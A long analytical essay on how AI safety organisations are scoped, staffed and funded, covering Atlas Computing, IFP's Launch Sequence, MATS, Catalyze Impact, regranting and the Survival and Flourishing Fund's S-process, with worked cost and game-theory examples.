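Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving has published a worked example of this kind of filtering for the security of AI systems. Chaver listed the main lines of work relevant to global catastrophe, compared the importance of each with the people and money already going into it, and asked which skills were missing. Chaver shortlisted five problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who can use dangerous capabilities, verifying what large computing clusters are doing, getting useful work from AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and dealing with rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without its developer's oversight.

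Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these five problems with existential risk in mind, the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers. By comparison, 150 to 200 contribute to the security of critical infrastructure alone, and about as many to epistemic security (people's ability to tell what is true). Chaver considers critical infrastructure important but leaves it off the list because it already has money, people and attention.

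The numbers are rough, since Chaver estimated the contributors organisation by organisation, probably missed work that is not public, and calls the investigation "relatively shallow". Headcount is also only part of neglectedness, since 200 people may be few for a problem the size of a national power grid. Chaver lists Atlas Computing among the organisations working on critical infrastructure, and Atlas expected its first strategists to choose from cybersecurity, biosecurity and epistemic security. Even with rough numbers, epistemic security would be a weak choice by Chaver's count. Atlas's later founder programme, which begins with the security of AI systems, is much closer to the shortlist.

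The shortlist can also show the stage at which work stops. In Chaver's account, a research organisation defines a problem and proposes a strategy, a technical organisation turns the strategy into something usable, and companies then adopt it because of sales, industry standards or regulation. The first stage works fairly well. A report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, became a voluntary standard that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cite in their safety policies. But outside the AI companies, there are often no technical organisations to develop such proposals. An intermediary trying to fill this gap would commission fewer reports and look for people who can build things.

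Chaver acknowledges two arguments against working on the shortlist at all. One is that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any security measure, so only aligning it matters. This argument is strong only if systems pass quickly from harmless to unstoppable. If they spend several years being dangerous but containable, security could matter a great deal during that time. The other is that better security could concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive attack. This applies more to some projects than to others, so each project's design should take it into account.

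### From a chosen problem to a plan

Once a problem passes the filter, the scoper has to find out whom it affects, who could fix it and who might misuse the fix. The answers can change the design completely. Atlas gives the example of a common proposal for AI in cybersecurity, in which one system finds vulnerabilities in software and another repairs them. The first system would help defenders, but it would also greatly help attackers. Atlas therefore prefers tools for formal verification, which could show that new software is free of certain flaws without anyone having to find the flaws in the old version. However, a proof covers only what the specification states, and good specifications are hard to write, so Miyazono is designing a research organisation to build tools that write and check them. Its partners include Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up temporary teams to produce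 a single piece of scientific infrastructure.

According to its job description for field strategists, Atlas expects each strategist to write at least two finished plans within six months. Each plan explains why advances in AI create a specific risk and describes the proposed intervention. It names the best people in the world to advise on the intervention, with statements from them that the solution is plausible, and the decision-makers who would act differently because of it, with statements from them that the plan is sufficient. It also identifies likely funders and how they would decide, the skills the founder needs, and where to find such a person. During the same six months, the strategist should work with a recruiter to approach possible founders and introduce one of them to funders.

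A cryptographer can judge whether a method for detecting tampering would work, but probably doesn't know whether an AI company would accept the delay it adds to each release. The company's head of security knows that, but may be unable to judge the cryptography. A plan that only the cryptographer has approved is likely to lead to a research paper rather than a method the company uses.

Both statements are easy to make, so neither proves much. Experts tend to be generous about ideas they will not have to carry out, and a strategist who asks ten people can quote only the three who were encouraging. It would help to report how many people the strategist asked and what the doubters said. The decision-maker's statement is much more informative if it includes a condition or a commitment. For example, the decision-maker might say that the company will let the team test its method on one internal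 model by June, and will adopt the method if it catches nine out of ten planted changes and slows a release by less than a day. If the decision-maker will not agree to any such terms, the original statement was probably just polite.

The project's design determines its budget. For the invented tampering problem, a team of five would cost an average of $250,000 per person a year. Computing and outside testing would add $350,000 a year, bringing the total to $1.6 million a year, or $3.2 million for two years. A funder might commit the first $800,000 and release the rest when the company allows the team's test. Such milestones protect the funder and give the leader an honest way to stop.

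Scoping costs little compared with these sums. Atlas offers strategists $140,000 to about $200,000 a year, so a strategist who writes two plans in six months costs $35,000 to $50,000 per plan in salary. If only one plan in five attracts a leader and funding, the cost per launched project rises to between $175,000 and $250,000, still less than 8% of the $3.2 million. Atlas hopes that senior strategists will work faster and develop three to five organisations at once, each over three to five months. That seems optimistic, given how long it can take to get an hour-long meeting with a senior official.

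The description of the leader comes last because it depends on everything before it, and it is easy to get wrong. Atlas believes that most of the organisations it has in mind need career professionals rather than the brilliant young generalists whom venture capitalists look for. It argues that many of the skills needed to start an organisation are needed only once, so Atlas can supply them. If that is right, the description can leave out fundraising experience and contacts in AI safety, and require experience that a strategist cannot supply, such as ten years of defending networks against foreign intelligence services.

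### What Atlas had launched by December 2026

Two companies had by this time come out of Atlas's earlier work. In March 2025 Miyazono announced that Earendil would take over a project on security hardware for AI chips, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jason Gross, whom Atlas had hired for ten months to work on the specification tool, later left and started Theorem Labs, which works on verifying software. Atlas had also helped with CSLib, an effort to express undergraduate computer science in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

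These are real results for an organisation that had spent less than $2 million. But they are weak evidence for the new method, because Earendil continued an existing Atlas project and the founder of Theorem Labs already worked at Atlas. Scoping a problem from nothing and then persuading a stranger to leave a career for it is harder. Miyazono has relevant experience, having run a venture studio at Protocol Labs that launched three companies and two nonprofits, according to Convergent Research.

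Hiring strategists took longer than Atlas planned. In November 2025 Miyazono expected the first group to start in December or January, and in February 2026 expected it to start later that quarter. Atlas was still advertising the job in July. Anyone who joined after that would not reach the six-month mark until 2027, so December 2026 is too early to judge the strategists by the organisations they have started.

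### Paying outsiders for ideas

The Institute for Progress (IFP) gets its plans from outsiders. Its Launch Sequence began in 2025 as 16 invited proposals for things America should build to prepare for advanced AI. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to send a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains a problem, shows why the market will not solve it fast enough, and sets out a concrete solution. If IFP likes the pitch, the author writes an outline and then, with help from editors and outside experts, a plan of up to 2,000 words. IFP expects this to take 8 to 14 weeks. It pays $10,000 for a published plan, or $1,000 to someone who supplies only the idea, provided IFP had not already thought of it. IFP then looks for funders and, where necessary, someone to lead the project. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its advisers, runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and so may be able to fund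 some of the plans.

An open call draws on far more people than a few strategists could interview, and little is lost when the ideas are poor. But someone writing a 2,000-word plan has less reason than a full-time strategist to spend months finding users and asking them for commitments. IFP has recognised part of this problem. It intended its first proposals mainly for the US government, and now says it will put much more work into vetting because it wants plans that philanthropists can fund immediately.

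IFP reports that several of the first 16 proposals have had an effect. One inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill, and another led to a philanthropic fund that will buy old drug-approval documents from biotechnology companies. Herbie Bradley, who proposed rewriting critical open-source software to remove a common class of security flaw, won grants to explore founding a nonprofit to do this. This is a good record for essays less than six months old, though it rests on IFP's own account. IFP also counts authors who are "continuing to build their solutions", such as Sella Nevo, who works at RAND on protecting AI models from the most capable states, but some of that work would have gone ahead without an essay.

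The open call has so far added little to the public collection. In September 2026, IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) listed 17 plans, only one of them published after the call. That plan, from May, is about delivering precision medicines to the right cells in the body. More may be in preparation, or IFP may have helped some founders privately. But if editing and vetting are the slow part, more pitches will not produce many more plans.

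### Should the person with the idea run the project?

Atlas and IFP both assume that one person can find a problem and another can solve it. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) makes the general case for dividing the work this way. In an ordinary application, one person has to diagnose what the field needs, design a project and propose themselves as its leader, and a grantmaker has to judge all of it together. Few people are good at every part. Those who understand the field best often have important jobs they do not want to leave, while a capable manager from another profession may not know what the field needs.

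Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 can diagnose a field's problems well, 100 can run an organisation well, and the two abilities are unrelated. About 10 people then have both. If somebody else supplies the plan, the number of possible leaders rises from 10 to 100. The gain would be smaller if people with one ability were more likely to have the other, but it would have to be much smaller for the argument to fail.

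Active grantmaking already separates the idea from the leader, but Kim thinks grantmakers are too busy to do it well. They mostly search among people they know. Sometimes they persuade someone to apply, find during the evaluation that the person is unsuitable, and have to reject an application they had asked for. Kim proposes publishing detailed plans and inviting people to apply to run them, so that the grantmaker only has to judge whether an applicant can carry out the plan. Kim wrote the essay after a conversation with Miyazono, so it should not count as independent support for Atlas's approach.

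An obvious objection to handing people a scoped problem is that they work harder and better on their own ideas. A founder who spent two years worrying about a problem will probably persist through setbacks, while an employee carrying out somebody else's plan might go back to a well-paid job. Knowledge also gets lost in the handover. The strategist may remember that a particular official went quiet when the conversation turned to liability, and a written plan won't include every such detail. A grantmaker who hands all the strategy to someone else may also become worse at judging grants, since seeing which projects fail is one of the few ways to learn what a field needs.

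Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme run by the charity AIM, is the usual example of founders taking up other people's ideas. Its researchers choose the ideas first, and it then invites people to apply to found charities based on them. It recommended six new ideas for the group that met from February to April 2026, and closed applications four months before the programme began. People who want to start a charity will evidently accept someone else's idea, and some no doubt become as devoted to it as if it were their own.

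The reply applies less well to AI safety. Another idea offered to the same group was to campaign for cage-free eggs in the Middle East, which applies a well-tested method in a new region, so the founders can learn from people who have done it elsewhere. A founder who sets out to protect AI models from foreign intelligence services has no such example, and will have to redesign the plan when the first company refuses to cooperate. That is much harder for someone who doesn't know the reasons behind the original plan. The programme also does not compare its founders with similar people who pursued their own ideas, so its results can't show which group does better.

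IFP's practice suggests a compromise. It accepts ideas from people who do not want to run them, but it is "especially excited" about proposals from people who plan to lead the project, and Bradley is exploring a nonprofit to carry out his own proposal. Atlas could get some of the same benefit by recruiting the leader earlier, after it has chosen the problem and spoken to users but before it has fixed the design. The leader would then start with the diagnosis, which takes a newcomer longest to acquire, and could still do much to shape the plan. However, Atlas would sometimes recruit a leader for a project that turns out to be impossible.

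### How bad scoping shows

The easiest fault to spot in a plan is that it names no specific user. "AI companies" and "policymakers" are too broad, because nobody can contact a whole group to ask whether it wants the result. If a plan for detecting tampering can't name a person at a company who has agreed to try the method, the scoper probably hasn't asked anyone or got a discouraging answer.

It can be hard to tell when a list of problems borrows from other lists. The protection of AI models from hostile states appears on Chaver's shortlist, in the Launch Sequence and in Atlas's programme, but these sources are not fully independent. The people who write such lists read each other's work and sometimes write for each other. Miyazono's proposal on sleeper agents, for example, is part of IFP's collection. Agreement between the lists is still some evidence, but less than it would be if they were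 independent. It may also mean that several organisations are about to hire for the same gap. A scoper who borrows a problem should at least check again who is working on it and consult a few specialists who have never seen the list.

Sometimes a plan looks complete, but the strategist can't find anyone to lead it. The strategist may have described someone who hardly exists, such as an expert in both chip design and international law who will work for a nonprofit salary. In other cases, suitable people exist but turn the job down. Their reasons are more useful than more comments from advisers, because they are the ones who would have to spend years on the plan. If five qualified candidates say that the companies will never cooperate, the strategist should rework the plan or drop the problem. If they like the plan but can't afford to leave their jobs, the scoping may be sound and the remaining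 problem is recruitment.

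## Finding the people to lead the work

Intermediaries specialise in different ways of filling leading roles. MATS trains newcomers and lets employers choose among them. Atlas Computing recruits a specialist for a problem somebody has already chosen. Catalyze Impact backs founders who bring their own ideas.

### Training newcomers

In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave some Stanford students $250,000 for a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each (Hazell 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

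A MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on research under a mentor from an AI company, a research group or a government institute, and receives housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS reports that it has had 446 fellows over four years and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. That would be about 45 people, a good by-product for a programme that mainly trains researchers.

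A fellowship carries little risk for anyone involved. The fellow gives up a summer, the funder spends a modest sum on each person, and an employer can look at three months of work before making an offer. But leaders take much longer to emerge. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the example of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Its founder got a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015, began safety research on the side in 2022, and joined MATS in 2023 before starting Apollo.

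Training programmes miss people whose main talent is running things. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, research skills made up half of an applicant's score for its empirical research track in summer 2026, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Those weights are sensible for choosing a researcher, but they would probably exclude a very good head of operations. Training programmes also miss most people in mid-career, since a head of security with a family is unlikely to resign for a 12-week fellowship.

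### Recruiting a specialist for a chosen problem

Atlas Computing designed its founder programme for people like that head of security. Atlas looks for people who have done security work for governments, AI companies or hardware makers, or who have an exceptional research record. Founders start from a rough direction, such as protecting models from theft or proving what a data centre is doing, and work out much of the project's scope themselves. They have up to two years, though Atlas is happy for them to finish sooner.

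Besides the statements from experts and decision-makers, each founder needs a founding team, advisers, milestones, conditional commitments from users, and a grant proposal developed with an interested donor whom Atlas introduces. The users' commitments are probably the hardest to get. An expert can give an opinion in an afternoon, but a company may have to persuade its own engineers and lawyers before it promises to adopt something.

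Atlas carries most of the financial risk. It pays each founder between $75,000 (six months at the bottom of the salary range) and $500,000 (two years at the top). If founders take a year on average, at a salary of $200,000, and one in three launches an organisation, each launch costs $600,000 in salaries, or 6% of the intended first grant of $10 million. That is a reasonable price if the organisations are good, but the programme has no published results yet.

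The founder risks their career. If no project suits both sides, Atlas will help the founder find another job, but it can't restore a senior post or a lapsed security clearance. A reader of Bergal's post suggested insurance for people who start organisations that bring talent into the field. Coefficient would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to people it had encouraged, if they failed and couldn't find a decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person. The reader expected most people to need only a few months of support, and six months at the higher rate would cost $30,000. Atlas or its funders could offer the same to specialists leaving government, which might persuade some who would otherwise refuse.

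Some of the programme's requirements work against its purpose. Atlas says it is probably wrong for people who want a stable role with a clear roadmap, but many of the career professionals it hopes to attract have spent decades in such roles. It also expects founders to be able and inclined to do some of this work without Atlas. Such people are more likely to persist, but more likely to have started something anyway, so Atlas can take less credit for what they achieve. Atlas also turns away people who already have an answer and want funding more than advice.

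### Backing founders with their own ideas

Catalyze Impact does accept people with an answer. In 2023, Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed a three-month programme where up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs would find co-founders and start organisations. It usefully set targets in advance: at least 30% of the organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, and at least three in five participants would find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the programme ended. Catalyze asked for $635,000 but had raised about $130,000 by 2024, so it ran a reduced version from November 2024 to February 2025.

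Catalyze later published profiles of the 11 organisations, which made both targets look difficult. At least seven organisations listed a single founder. Seven were seeking $700,000 or less. Meeting the 30 per cent target would take four organisations, so all of the other four would have had to raise more than $1 million, unless some organisations raised more than they asked for.

Catalyze later reported early results for three organisations that it considered promising. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research $110,000, and Wiser Human $15,000 of the $400,000 it wanted. It was too early to apply the one-year test, and Catalyze's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* aims to give a new organisation only about $50,000 to $300,000. Still, these sums are far from $1 million, and Catalyze gave no total for the whole cohort. Participants estimated that the programme had saved them about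 11 months on average. They may be right, but founders who have just finished a three-month programme are not well placed to judge how they would have done without it.

Coordinal's early success did not last long. Two founders from the cohort, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, had each presented a project to automate safety research before they joined forces. By Mehta's account, they won no grants but closed a $125,000 investment. They would have counted as a success on Catalyze's four-month test, but they split in October 2025. Mehta started again with a new co-founder in November, split from that person in late January, and wound the company down in early 2026.

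The founder bears most of the risk on this route. Catalyze planned stipends of about $2,400 a month, less than a fifth of the lowest salary at Atlas, and after the programme founders have to live on whatever they can raise. Catalyze observed in its proposal that independent research is a poor option for people with a mortgage and a family, and an unfunded start-up is not much better. So the route is likely to miss many senior people. Able managers without a project idea can still take part, because Catalyze set out to pair them with researchers who had one. But nobody will take up a problem through this route unless a researcher proposes working on it.

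### What a placement rate can show

MATS's figure of 80% is the best-known evidence that any of these programmes works. But MATS admits only about one applicant in twenty, so it chooses people who were likely to do well anyway, and its effect depends on how many of them would have entered the field without it.

If 80% of a cohort of 120 fellows go on to work in AI safety, and 60% of equally able rejected applicants do too, the programme accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 96 fellows who enter the field, 72 would have entered anyway, so the programme adds 24. The table shows how much this number depends on the share of rejected applicants who enter the field. Its last column divides the cohort's stipends and computing budgets, $27,000 per fellow or $3.24 million in total, by the number of people the programme adds. Housing and staff would add to the cost.

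| Equally able rejected applicants who enter the field | Effect of the programme | Extra people from 120 fellows | Stipend and computing cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | 60 | $54,000 |
| 60% | 20 points | 24 | $135,000 |
| 75% | 5 points | 6 | $540,000 |

MATS has not reported what its rejected applicants went on to do, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. Many of them keep trying. Of about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Ryan Kidd, now co-director of MATS, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes before joining the MATS pilot, according to Bergal's post.

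MATS could make the comparison fairly cheaply. MATS (2026) describes making about 120 offers for summer 2026 and putting about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. These two groups are much more alike than fellows and ordinary rejected applicants. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second entered the field, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Combining three such cohorts would reduce the margin to about 8 points. MATS would have to track everyone in both groups and account for people who got in from the waiting list or on a later attempt.

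The same analysis gives some reason to think that luck decides many close cases. Across three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test helped predict who would get in, but not how well they would do. However, these results cover only the people MATS admitted, who were all fairly strong, so they don't show that the average rejected applicant was just as good. A lottery for the last 20 places in each cohort would settle the question better than any further analysis of application forms.

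The programme could still be valuable if the figure were low, because people who would have entered the field anyway may enter sooner or do better work. Bergal quotes a grantmaker who credits a fellowship and a career grant with those effects. If MATS helped each of the 72 people in the example enter the field six months earlier, it would add 36 years of work. The 24 extra people would add 240 years if each stayed for a decade, so most of the benefit would come from bringing in new people.

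A fellowship may also help the fellow more than it helps the field. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger CV may only help a fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to another capable applicant. In that case, the field gains little unless employers have more vacancies than good candidates. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

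A placement rate also doesn't measure what kind of work people do in their jobs. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

### What people in the field say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, what had shaped their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. One part of the survey asked them to name their four most important influences without prompting, so they could name a partner or their own curiosity.

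In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's team for this work was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued early on that AI could cause human extinction. Only 6 of the 329 respondents named MATS, though it had far fewer alumni then.

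These answers are good evidence that programmes can change careers, and they fit the detailed stories that Bergal collected from eight people. But the survey reached people who were in the field or close to it, so it can't show how many members of the same university groups went into unrelated careers, or how many respondents would have found another way in. The 60% figure also partly reflects how much Coefficient funds, because a funder that supports most of the well-known programmes will have grantees on most people's lists. Bergal, whose team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, wrote the post to encourage more people to do this work.

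The stories are also a poor guide to recruiting a 45-year-old specialist. All eight people met the ideas that brought them into the field by the end of university, mostly through friends, books or student groups. Student groups won't reach the specialist, who may also have no friends in the field. Atlas has much less evidence about this kind of recruiting than MATS does.

### Too few mentors and senior leaders

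MATS needs about 100 mentors for each cohort of about 120 fellows. If each mentor gives three hours a week for 12 weeks, they give 3,600 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work. Many of these experienced mentors could be leading new organisations. Doubling the number of fellows would mean finding another 100 mentors or asking each to supervise twice as many people.

Completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over three cohorts. Most applicants seem to be fairly junior. In the latest cohort, 67% had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification. The recorded share with a doctorate fell from 28% to 8% from one cohort to the next, but the published categories leave out about a quarter of the latest applicants, so the real fall was probably smaller.

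Experienced people are harder to find, and fewer organisations look for them. Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with experienced machine learning professionals to draw them into AI safety research, has closed. One reader of its announcement knew of no other organisation doing the same work, and another asked whether Arkose had tracked what the professionals did after their calls. A funder would need that record to judge such a service, since a handful of senior people changing careers could justify hundreds of calls.

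Bergal believes that many of the people now joining established research and policy groups could instead found or help lead organisations that bring talent into the field. When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about this, he was less sure: "I don't know how many of them have that capability." His doubt is reasonable, because a good researcher has usually had little practice at managing staff, negotiating with companies or dismissing people. Even established organisations sometimes need new leaders. Constellation, for example, was looking for a new chief executive when Bergal wrote the post.

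Recruiting experienced people from other jobs doesn't increase their number. Catalyze listed among its own risks that it might take talented people away from better uses of their time. If Atlas recruits a company's best security engineer to found a nonprofit, it should subtract the value of what that engineer would have done to protect the company's models when it counts the nonprofit's benefits.

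### Several claims on one founder

Several organisations mention Theorem, the software verification company that Jason Gross started after leaving Atlas, when describing their own work. MATS lists it among its alumni's start-ups, and Atlas describes it as an outcome of Atlas's research. Hazell cites a Coefficient grantmaker's encouragement of Theorem's founders as an example of what grantmakers achieve. Similarly, Luthien's founder went through both MATS and Catalyze.

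All of these claims can be true. If a founder needed both the training and the incubator, each provider can truthfully say that the company would not exist without its help, and a funder who adds up the claims will count one company twice. If either would have been enough, the company would still exist without one of them, but not without both. A funder comparing programmes should therefore ask for founders' names before adding up the totals, and ask the founders which kinds of help they could have done without.

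The people running the programmes overlap as well. Kidd made a personal grant to Catalyze while co-directing MATS and advising Catalyze without pay. At the time, Kidd also sat on the board of LISA, the office where Catalyze wanted to hold its programme. Kidd disclosed these ties, and added that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and the people who know a new organisation best will often have a stake in it. But praise from one of these programmes for another should carry less weight than praise from someone with no connection to either.

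### When the founder leaves

An organisation that depends on one person can fail even with a good plan and funding. In Atlas's model, the founder holds the relationships with users and knows the reasons behind the plan. If the founder resigns a year into a $10 million grant, the companies that promised to test the product may not keep their promises to a successor they don't know.

The usual protection against losing a leader is to have a co-founder. If each founder has an 80% chance of staying for two years, one in five organisations with a single founder will lose its leader in that time. With two founders who could each run the organisation alone, the chance of losing both is 4% if they decide independently. Often they don't, because disagreements between founders are a reason to leave, as Coordinal's two splits in four months suggest. Two founders who have only just met may be a greater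 risk than one founder with a capable deputy.

Atlas can reduce the damage from a founder's departure more easily than most incubators, because its field strategists stay. A strategist who keeps in touch with the users and advisers could help find a replacement without starting again. Funders can help by agreeing at the start who would take over and by releasing the money in stages. Atlas and the funders need to raise the subject before the first payment, even though nobody wants to discuss resignation while the founder is still enthusiastic.

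## Bringing funders together and splitting the cost

A project with a good plan and a leader can still be slow to get its first payment, because funders who like it have a reason to wait for each other. Lightcone Commons contrasts donors with business investors, who want to get in first because early money buys the most equity per dollar. Donors get no equity, so each would prefer to go last and keep its money for things that nobody else will fund.

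Suppose a project needs $300,000, and two funders each value it as much as $500,000 of their other grants. Either would be willing to pay the full cost, for a gain of $200,000, but would gain $500,000 if the other paid instead. If they don't talk, each does better to wait if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to pay, and to pay if it thinks the chance is lower, because a 40% chance of gaining $500,000 is worth the same as a certain $200,000. If each pays with a probability of exactly 40%, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. There is then a 36% chance that neither pays and the project gets nothing, and a 16% chance that both pay and it gets twice what it needs.

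Unlike the founder, funder and user in the earlier example, each funder here is willing to act alone, yet the project still fails more than a third of the time. The two funders gain $200,000 each on average. If they agreed to pay $150,000 each, they would gain $350,000 each with certainty, so an intermediary that arranged this could raise their combined average gain by $300,000.

### Advisers, pooled funds, regrantors and databases

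An adviser such as Longview leaves every decision to the individual donor. It can reduce how much its clients wait for one another by telling one donor that another is interested and suggesting how they might share a grant. It has no such influence over funders who aren't its clients.

In a pooled fund, donors let the fund's managers decide which projects to support. The managers pay from one account, so donors don't have to wait for each other to back a particular project, although each may still wait for the others to contribute to the fund. AISTOF has itself joined a larger pool, the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs. According to the institute, the project has £27 million for research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees.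 AISTOF could hardly have handled that many applications alone, but it presumably gave up some say over individual grants by joining.

AI companies also have a reason to wait for one another, since better ways of testing models help all of them and each can hope that a competitor will pay for the research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* combines money from the forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and two other philanthropic partners. A separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the fund, which matters because some of the research evaluates the companies' own models. The fund has a little over $10 million, which is small given its backers' wealth and about what Coefficient Giving approved for Jacob Tsimerman's institute alone. Its most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025.

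Regranting is faster because no committee has to agree. At Manifund, each regrantor gets a budget, chooses projects alone and makes the grants in public, usually with a comment explaining why. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026. The grants total $5.1 million and average about $15,000.

Manifund's regrantors often fund the same project without a formula for splitting the cost, so the one who cares most about it can end up paying the most. In February 2026, five of them gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda, who had asked Forethought to apply, gave $200,000, while Ryan Kidd gave $5,000. Seven of the eight largest projects in that budget year had more than one regrantor. Anyone can see how much a project has already raised, so two regrantors are unlikely to cover the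 same expense by accident.

Giving individuals this much freedom also has risks. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspected that the field was returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. That year the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave budgets to regrantors before the exchange collapsed. Young set aside the fraud at FTX and asked which grants had done the most harm. Manifund's public comments help answer such questions because they record what regrantors believed when they made a grant and sometimes disclose a conflict of interest.

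The website grantmaking.ai aims to give every organisation, independent researcher and fund in AI safety a public profile. Grantees can add how much they want to raise and how long their money will last, and experienced reviewers can publish their favourite projects and explain their choices. Applications are mostly public, although applicants can keep some sensitive details private. This should save each new donor from gathering the same information. However, the site doesn't settle how donors should split the cost, and it might encourage them to wait, since a donor who sees three others praising a project can reasonably expect one of them to pay.

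Two funders can also run a single call for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a collaboration with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Applicants were promised final decisions within eight weeks. A joint call is simple and fairly quick, but the funders have to want the same kind of project.

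The remaining arrangement is a joint round, in which funders consider the same applications at the same time, even if they disagree on a lot. The table compares joint rounds with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who sees the applications | Speed | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (Longview) | Each donor | Adviser and donor | Up to the donor | Adviser's staff |
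| Pooled fund (AISTOF) | Fund managers | Fund managers | Meant for urgent gaps | About one full-time member of staff |
| Pooled fund (AI Safety Fund) | Independent administrator | Administrator | Occasional calls | Administrator's staff |
| Regranting (Manifund) | Each regrantor | Anyone | As soon as a regrantor decides | Regrantors' time |
| Public database (grantmaking.ai) | Reviewers in its own round, otherwise each donor | Anyone, except for sensitive details | About two weeks from priority deadline to decisions (plan) | Reviewers' time |
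| Joint round (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | Funders, on evaluators' advice | Evaluators and funders | Six to eight months, with faster early grants | 30 hours or more per evaluator |
| Joint round (Lightcone Commons) | Each funder, or evaluators it chooses | Funders, evaluators and direct grantors | Two months from deadline to decision, then about a month to payment | 5% on top of the grants |

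### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs its joint rounds using the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". In one 2023 round, six evaluators advised two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Evaluators state how valuable each successive dollar would be to a project, which economists call a marginal value function, rather than giving the project a score or naming a single sum. The value of each extra dollar usually falls as the grant grows, because the first $100,000 might pay for a founder and the third $100,000 for a nicer office.

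The software then lets the evaluators take turns spending their budgets. At each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the project where that evaluator estimates the next dollar is worth most, given what each project has already received. In this invented example, two evaluators have $300,000 each and spend it in steps of $100,000.

| Project | Evaluator A's value for the first, second and third $100,000 | Evaluator B's value for the same |
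|---|---|---|
| Security tool | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 5, 1 |
| Training course | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Policy report | 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4 |

Evaluator A goes first and gives $100,000 to the security tool. Evaluator B also likes the tool best, but the tool already has its first $100,000 and B values a second $100,000 at only 5, so B funds the policy report. In the next two rounds, A funds the training course and then the tool again, while B funds the report both times. The tool ends up with $200,000, the course with $100,000 and the report with $300,000.

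If B went first, B would pay for the tool's first $100,000 and have less left for the report. The tool, the course and the report would then get $200,000 each. The order of turns matters when the steps are this large, but it would hardly matter with steps of $1,000, because the evaluators would take turns paying for the tool until each preferred something else.

Because the software stores everyone's valuations, it can quickly recalculate the grants for different budgets. A funder can see what would happen if A controlled $500,000 and B $100,000 before deciding how far to trust each of them. Unlike a committee that votes, the S-process also lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that doesn't interest the others.

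The method takes a lot of evaluators' time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the fund's 2026 round, the fourth in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz took part. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and the fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, which allows at most about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours, and thought the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

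The first filter also gets money to urgent projects. The fund gives "speculation grantors" their own budgets for quick grants, and a project normally has to win one of these grants before the evaluators will consider it. The fund then counts the early grant towards whatever the evaluators recommend, and if the early grant was larger, the project keeps the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts these differences at $590,000 in total, less than 2% of the money in that year's main round. The speculation grantors rarely gave much more than the evaluators later thought right, perhaps partly because early grants tend to be small.

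### A round of Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opens this method to more funders and changes several of the rules (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder and look through the applications before committing any money.

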